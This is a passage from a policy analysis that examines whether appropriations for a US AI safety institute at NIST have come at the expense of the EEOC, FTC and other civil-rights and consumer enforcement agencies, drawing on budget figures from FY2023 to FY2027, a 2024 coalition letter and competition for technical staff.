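The same method gives a modest cost even for a much bigger institute. If Congress gave the institute the $100 million a year that Jay Obernolte proposed, the EEOC's proportional share of the extra $90 million would be a loss of about $500,000, or the cost of about three employees. But appropriators would be more likely to look for particular programs to cut when they needed that much money, so a proportional estimate would be less reliable.

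### What happened when the institute gained

If the institute's funding came out of the enforcement agencies' budgets, those budgets should have fallen when its funding rose, and perhaps recovered when it did not. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Institute | NIST as a whole | EEOC | FTC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | Did not exist | 1,694.3 | 455.0 | 430.0 |
| FY2024 | Up to 10 | 1,460.0 | 455.0 | 425.7 |
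| FY2025 | 10 | 1,156.9 | 455.0 | 425.7 |
| FY2026 | Up to 10 | 1,847.1 | 435.4 | 383.6 |
| FY2027, president's request | 27 | 853.9 | 455.5 | 426.7 |
| FY2027, House bill | No figure in the committee's summary | 1,300 | 379.5 | In a separate bill |

FY2024 is the most useful year to examine because the institute's funding went from nothing to $10 million. Congress kept the EEOC at $455 million, a better result than most agencies in the same bill got. The FBI, NASA, the National Science Foundation and the Legal Services Corporation all received less than in FY2023, though that year's totals included some one-off money. The FTC lost about $4 million, but its funding was in a different bill.

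The best evidence for displacement is that the EEOC's budget stopped growing in the year the institute received its first appropriation. The budget had risen in five of the previous six years, from $364.5 million in FY2017 to $455 million in FY2023, or by about $15 million a year on average. The EEOC had asked for another $26.1 million in the year growth stopped, and an increase of $10 million would have been ordinary by recent standards.

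The debt-limit law is a more convincing explanation. Its caps took effect in the same year, and budgets across the bill stopped growing or fell. The EEOC also asked for a larger increase in FY2025 and was refused again, even though the institute got nothing extra. That refusal is weak evidence because the full-year continuing resolution repeated many of the previous year's amounts.

In FY2026 the institute's budget was flat again, while the EEOC lost $19.6 million and the FTC lost $42.1 million. The Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the fourth signatory of the 2023 joint statement, shares an account with several other legal divisions, and Congress cut that account from $1,090 million to $900 million. The largest losses for civil-rights and consumer enforcement therefore came in a year when the institute's budget did not grow.

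Earmarks and construction account for all of the $690 million increase in NIST's total funding in FY2026, when the EEOC's budget fell. The research earmarks alone were about 20 times the EEOC's decrease. If any money moved from the EEOC to NIST that year, it went to local projects chosen by members of Congress, not to AI testing.

### Cut together, and raised together

In his FY2027 request, President Trump asked Congress for more money for the institute, the EEOC and the FTC. House appropriators instead proposed cutting NIST by 29.6% and the EEOC by 12.8%. NIST's laboratories would lose 14%, slightly more than the EEOC.

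The agencies that would gain money under the House bill are mostly in law enforcement and security. The Justice Department would gain $1.6 billion, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports of sensitive technology, would gain $215 million. The Legal Services Corporation, which pays for civil legal aid, would lose half its budget, and the Commission on Civil Rights would lose 18%. The EEOC's cut fits this pattern. House Republicans say the bill "right-sizes federal agencies" and ends diversity programs, and neither aim is related to paying for AI tests.

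The same bill contains $1.075 billion for 1,226 earmarked projects, about 19 times what the EEOC would lose. A large share of that money, $274.6 million, would again come from NIST's research account, according to the text of the House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026). A House member who wanted to spare the EEOC would find far more money in these earmarks than in the institute's budget.

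Four annual budgets and one set of proposals are too few to detect a small effect. One of the four budgets mostly repeated the previous year's, and another followed a change of president. The EEOC's budget often moves by more than $10 million from one year to the next, so a loss of a million or two could easily go unnoticed. Nobody can observe the budget Congress would have passed without an institute. But the figures are evidence against a large or regular tradeoff between funding the institute and funding enforcement.

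### The unfinished budget for FY2027

None of these FY2027 proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill by 32 votes to 28 on 13 May (*Committee Approves FY27 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not publish the text of its version until 12 November.

In the meantime, agencies have been running on a stopgap law. The House passed it on 1 September (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026), and it lasts until 11 December. Senator Mike Rounds, who helped request the institute's first $10 million and now sits on the appropriations committee, expected another stopgap "until sometime in February or March" (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

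On 8 December House appropriators introduced a measure that would extend the stopgap to 19 March 2027 (Smith, 2026, *House Appropriators Introduce CR Through March 19, 2027*). It would provide full-year money only for Congress, military construction and veterans' programs (House Appropriations Committee, 2026, *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open*). If it passes, the institute, the EEOC and the FTC will generally stay at their FY2026 levels for almost half the fiscal year, and none of them can gain much at another's expense before spring.

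Far larger demands could leave less money for all three when Congress returns to the full-year bills. In November the administration asked for $30.1 billion to modernize air traffic control, then within a week raised the request to $50.1 billion, about 5,000 times the institute's annual budget. The Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills* reports that request and a push for more defense money.

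### Looking for an explicit trade

A deliberate trade might leave a record, such as an amendment moving money from one body to the other. Congress does make choices of this kind. In May 2026 Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on the House Appropriations Committee, proposed reserving at least $30 million of a Justice Department legal account for its Public Integrity Section, which prosecutes corruption. That account also pays for the Civil Rights Division, so the proposal would have left less money for other government lawyers. The committee rejected it by 29 votes to 25 (House Appropriations Committee, *Full Committee Votes*, 2026).

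None of the appropriations committees' published summaries of the FY2026 and FY2027 bills describes a trade-off between the institute and the EEOC. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists the competing priorities the committee tried to balance: "law enforcement, national security, economic development, scientific research, and space exploration". The institute might come under science or security, but workplace discrimination does not fit easily under any of these, which suggests that the EEOC's main difficulty is being a small agency among very large ones.

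The House science committee's debate over the institute's future budget didn't focus on the enforcement agencies either. Roll Call reported no member objecting that Obernolte's $100 million would come from another agency, though members had little reason to object on those grounds, since the money was only being authorized, not appropriated.

This evidence is fairly weak because subcommittee leaders settle many small sums in private, and somebody may have traded a few million dollars without writing it down. A hearing transcript might also contain an exchange that no summary mentions.

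The House documents for FY2027 contain one case in which AI work would displace other work, and it concerns present harms. The House committee directed the National Institute of Justice, which funds research on crime, to support a new national center for detecting manipulated and AI-generated evidence. The committee provided no extra money, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026), published by an association that lobbies for social science. The institute's budget would stay at $22 million, 27% below its FY2025 level. The committee also encouraged the institute to study how AI affects sexual violence. Any money it spends on these subjects would have to come from its other research.

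The AI Safety Institute's share of NIST's research account works in much the same way. In both cases, competition for money is strongest among researchers at the same agency who draw on a single account.

### The coalition letter of April 2024

In April 2024, many groups worried about catastrophic risk and many worried about present harms signed the same letter, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2024), one of the five organizations that led the effort. The letter asked Congress to meet NIST's FY2025 request of $48 million for AI work, including the institute. If these groups had seen the institute's funding as a contest, they would probably have lobbied on opposite sides.

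The letter's other leaders included groups from both sides, with the Center for AI Safety working on catastrophic risk and Public Knowledge on consumer protection. The remaining two were Americans for Responsible Innovation and BSA, a software industry association. More than 80 organizations signed, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups concerned with losing control of AI. A technology center belonging to the Leadership Conference, a civil-rights coalition, also signed.

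These groups probably had different reasons for supporting NIST, but in 2024 the institute's remit still covered both kinds of work.

Companies also signed, but their support is less reassuring. OpenAI and Microsoft could expect NIST to give them voluntary standards, which cannot lead to a fine. Workday signed in the same month that the EEOC told a court that discrimination law could cover the company's hiring software. A company in that position might well prefer a better-funded standards laboratory to a better-funded EEOC. This does not prove that Workday opposed money for the EEOC, but some members of such a broad alliance may have wanted NIST's work as a substitute for enforcement.

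The Federation of American Scientists' announcement of the letter mentions no request for the EEOC, the FTC or the CFPB. The EEOC's omission is striking because the letter went to the leaders of the subcommittees that write both its budget and NIST's, and the EEOC was asking them for $33 million more at the time. A critic could say that civil-rights groups used some of their influence to support NIST when they could have supported an enforcement agency.

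Coalition letters usually make a single request, because each addition gives some group a reason not to sign, and BSA's members would probably have refused to campaign for more investigators. The civil-rights groups could still lobby for the EEOC separately. The institute also got no increase for FY2025 despite the letter. The letter shows that many groups on both sides saw a common interest in NIST, but it is weak evidence of how hard any of them worked for the enforcement agencies.

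### Competition for skilled staff

All four bodies have wanted people with the technical skill to examine AI systems, and few such people will accept a federal salary. If only a few dozen good candidates apply to the government each year, each one the institute hires could leave one fewer for the enforcement agencies, even if the budgets are separate.

Competition for experts is more plausible than competition for money, because the supply of experts cannot grow as quickly as an appropriation. Obernolte's two withdrawn amendments, which the House Science Committee Republicans list, could have increased that competition, because an institute with $100 million and no limit on hiring could attract people the FTC also hoped to recruit.

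The institute and the enforcement agencies only partly compete for the same staff. The institute needs people who can test whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. An enforcement agency more often needs someone who can read a company's records, spot a missing test and explain the problem to a judge. An EEOC case might depend on a labor economist who has never built a language model. Private companies also compete for staff much more strongly than other federal offices do.

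Since early 2025, the enforcement agencies have mostly been losing technologists or leaving them with little to do. An expert who joined the institute in 2026 probably did not turn down a job investigating lenders at the CFPB, because the CFPB had hardly any such work. Competition for recruits would become more serious if a future administration tried to rebuild all four bodies at once.

### Lawmakers' time and attention

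Congress has limited time for AI, but it divides the work among committees much as it divides the money. The science committees handle NIST, and other committees write the laws that the FTC, the EEOC and the CFPB enforce, so time spent on the institute does not directly take time from a bill on hiring discrimination. Bills on the two subjects do compete for floor votes in the House and Senate, where leaders have room for only a few technology bills a year.

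Lawmakers can also trade one kind of protection for another without moving any money. Obernolte and Lori Trahan's draft framework, for example, combines safety rules for frontier models with limits on state AI laws. If the final version kept states from bringing cases like the one Massachusetts settled over student loans, people facing present harms would lose protection in exchange for progress on frontier safety.

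But that bargain is a political choice, and the institute does not depend on it, because Obernolte's separate bill would also write the institute into law. The science committee amended that bill to include research on explaining how AI models reach their results. Such research could help lenders give applicants the true reasons for a refusal, so a bill mostly about testing advanced models might also help consumer enforcement.

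The most persuasive case for real competition over resources comes from the FTC, where officials have to divide existing staff among investigations. Its safety investigation of leading AI developers draws on a smaller staff than the agency had under Khan. A lawyer or technologist who spends months on the developers' documents cannot spend those months on a store whose cameras wrongly identify shoppers as thieves. Buolamwini's warning about resources and attention applies more directly here than to the institute's appropriation.

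But closing the institute would not free any FTC staff from that investigation. The FTC could save time by relying on the institute's tests, if the two cooperated. Whether the investigation is a good use of staff depends on what it finds and on what the FTC would otherwise have investigated. Under its present leadership, that might have been more cases about exaggerated advertising or safeguards against bias, rather than another case like Rite Aid.

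Attention to AI also isn't a fixed quantity. In 2023, catastrophic risk got more publicity than ever before while the enforcement agencies were expanding their own work on AI. In 2025, both concerns lost ground under a new administration. If attention to one simply came at the expense of the other, one would have gained while the other lost in at least one of those years.
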